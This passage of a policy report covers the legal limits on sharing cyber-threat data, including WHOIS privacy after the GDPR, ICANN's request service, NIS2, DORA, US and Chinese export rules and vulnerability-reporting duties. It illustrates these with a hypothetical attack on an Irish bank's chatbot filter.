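Privacy advocates answer that the old system harmed people too. *Privacy at ICANN*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, argues that a public register suited the few researchers who had domains in the 1980s but now exposes millions of people to harassment and spam. The Internet Governance Project pointed out in 2018 that most fields would stay public, including those the domain system depends on. Before the change, Krebs on Security (2018) reported that privacy advocates complained of spammers and stalkers plundering the records, while security specialists used the same records to catch them.

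The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, also suggested an alternative, a web form that would forward a message to a domain's owner without revealing the owner's address, according to TorrentFreak's *WHOIS Limits Under GDPR Will Make Pirates Harder to Catch, Groups Fear*. The form would help someone warn the innocent owner of a hacked site, but an investigator could not use it to find a criminal's other domains, and a criminal would be unlikely to reply.

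Investigators can also ask for the hidden details. Since November 2023 ICANN has run a service that forwards requests to the company that sold the domain, which decides whether to answer. Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt* reports more than 3,700 requests in two years. The companies approved 29% of the 3,337 requests they had closed and refused 61%. The refusal rate somewhat overstates their reluctance, because the system counted misdirected requests as refusals. Tucows, a large registrar that left the service, said that a fifth of the requests it had been getting were misdirected, many from people who needed help with their own accounts.

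Speed is the bigger problem for threat data. About 65% of the specialists in the 2021 survey said they needed an answer within a day for phishing and malware, while the policy that ICANN was then considering allowed ten working days. *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (October 2026) describes a more recent trial in which police will be able to sign in through the FBI and Interpol for urgent cases, which registrars must handle within 24 hours. The trial covers only emergencies such as threats to life or critical infrastructure, so it does not help security companies investigating ordinary phishing.

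EU law already goes further than ICANN's service. Article 28 of the NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires domain companies to publish registration data that are not personal and to answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. Companies must therefore publish some of the details they hid after the GDPR. Rickert notes in *NIS2* that Germany's version took effect in December 2025.

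### Legal limits and caution

The domain companies had a financial reason to hide data. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in 2018 nobody could fine a registrar for hiding too much. The Irish bank's lawyers face the same imbalance. If they approve a transfer and a regulator objects, the bank may be fined, but if they refuse and another bank falls for the same attack, the other bank bears the loss.

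The law does forbid the bank to send whole conversations to members who need only the attacker's text, or to let engineers in China read customers' messages without showing that the data have equivalent protection there. But a lawyer who therefore blocks the whole log also blocks the address of the fake page and the hidden instructions, which the bank is allowed to publish on its website. The registrars made the same mistake when they hid the details of companies along with those of private individuals.

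The bank can prevent much of this if, before an attack, it decides which log fields its analysts may send without asking, signs the contracts and keeps personal details in a separate file. An analyst can then send the unrestricted fields within minutes and leave the rest to the lawyers.

### American and Chinese limits on exports

The United States regulates data exports for national security reasons, mainly when the recipient is in, or controlled from, a country it distrusts. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect in April 2025, covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It bans selling or licensing large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to people or companies connected with those countries, and sets security conditions for supplying such data to vendors and staff with such connections. The rule applies to health or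 financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, and to combinations of identifiers, such as an account name with an internet address, on more than 100,000.

The American rule hardly affects the Irish bank's own log, because the bank's customers are mostly European. It could affect the American sharing body if that body pooled logs from hundreds of members and a Chinese-owned supplier had access to the pool. A supplier in Singapore would count as Chinese if a Chinese company owned half of it. Replacing names with codes would not exempt the logs, because the rule covers data even when they are anonymised or encrypted. By contrast, properly anonymised data can be sent anywhere under EU rules.

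The rule would not normally cover a list of hostile servers and file fingerprints, because such a list does not link identifiers to Americans. But none of the rule's exemptions is specific to threat sharing, so a sharing body that exchanges chatbot conversations would have to count how many Americans appear in them, which was never necessary for lists of addresses.

China restricts exports of both personal information and "important data", a broad category for data that could harm national security or the economy. Rules from March 2024 eased these restrictions. A company that does not run critical infrastructure can send abroad the non-sensitive personal information of up to 100,000 people a year without filing anything. Financial account details count as sensitive. Sending them abroad requires a standard contract or certification, or a government security assessment if they concern 10,000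 people or more. Companies need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them or announced publicly that it is.

If the Irish bank's supplier is in China, it may return the bank's own logs, because the 2024 rules exempt foreign data that a company only processes in China. If it also finds the same attack in a Chinese bank's logs, it could send the hidden text to Ireland without much difficulty, but it would have to use one of the export procedures to send the Chinese customers' conversations. In practice, the Chinese rules on vulnerabilities are a greater obstacle than the rules on personal data.

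### Duties to report to governments

Some governments require companies to hand over security information. The Irish bank's attack could trigger several of these duties at once.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's vulnerability rules, since September 2021 | Makers of network products in China | Learning of a vulnerability in their own product | 48 hours |
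| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| DORA, since January 2025 | Banks and other financial firms in the EU | A major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after discovering it |

Chinese rules require product makers to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid anyone in China to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who finds an unpublished flaw in an American model may therefore tell its developer, but not an American organisation that shares threat data.

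In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba's cloud division discovered Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in software used worldwide, and privately told the volunteers who maintain the software, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw to it promptly.

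The Cyber Resilience Act covers fewer vulnerabilities, because makers must report one only when they have reliable evidence that attackers are using it. A flaw that a researcher reports in good faith does not trigger this duty. Makers send their reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the Asian supplier sells its filter as software in the EU, the attack on the Irish bank would probably qualify, although the supplier might argue that a missed message is an expected error rather than a vulnerability. If it only runs the filter as an online service, the act may not apply.

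The bank must report a major incident to its financial supervisor under DORA. If the attack exposed customers' data, the bank must also notify the privacy regulator within 72 hours, unless the risk to customers is low. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the Council's plan for one entry point in each country, where companies could report under several laws. The Commission had proposed a single entry point for the whole EU.

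NIS2 adds voluntary sharing to these duties. Article 29 obliges EU countries to let organisations exchange information on threats, near misses, vulnerabilities and attack methods, and Article 30 lets organisations notify the authorities of events that they need not report. A voluntary notice must not create new obligations for the sender. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that sharing can trigger reporting duties, but it doesn't cover warnings between companies. For banks, DORA's provisions on sharing replace those of NIS2, so the Irish bank would rely on Article 45 of DORA.

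### Whether government stores make attacks easier

Thieves could steal a government's store of reported vulnerabilities, as they could any other, and the government could use it for its own attacks. Both have happened with vulnerabilities that an agency found itself. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows vulnerability secret for use in espionage, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used the same tool to spread. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

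The worry about offensive use is strongest for China. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry passes vulnerability reports to other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the reporting rules probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown vulnerabilities. The evidence is circumstantial, because neither the researchers nor Microsoft could link a particular report to a particular attack, and Chinese hackers could have found more vulnerabilities by themselves. But foreign companies can have reason to be careful without proof, and Microsoft cited similar reporting laws when it restricted its early-warning programme. The Irish bank must also decide how much to share, because whatever it tells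 a Chinese supplier about a vulnerability in the supplier's filter may reach the ministry within two days.

Dozens of European security specialists raised a similar objection to the Cyber Resilience Act in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that reporting unrepaired vulnerabilities within 24 hours would give many government bodies access to them. They asked for a ban on using the reports for espionage or attacks, and for a deadline that would start only once the maker had a fix.

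EU lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but limited what the reports reveal. The fuller 72-hour notice describes the general nature of the vulnerability and of the attack, so the maker need not supply a working exploit. The national team that receives a report may delay passing it to teams in other countries if spreading it would be dangerous, and in exceptional cases ENISA gets only basic information at first. The strongest argument for the European rule is that it applies to vulnerabilities criminals are already exploiting, so a thief who stole the reports would learn less than one who stole reports of vulnerabilities that nobody had yet attacked.

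Even so, one group of attackers may know of a vulnerability that hundreds of others do not, and a general description is enough for some of those others to exploit it, especially with an AI model's help. The Irish bank and its supplier can reduce the danger if they repair the filter before they write the fuller notice, but three days is often too little time to repair a learned detector.
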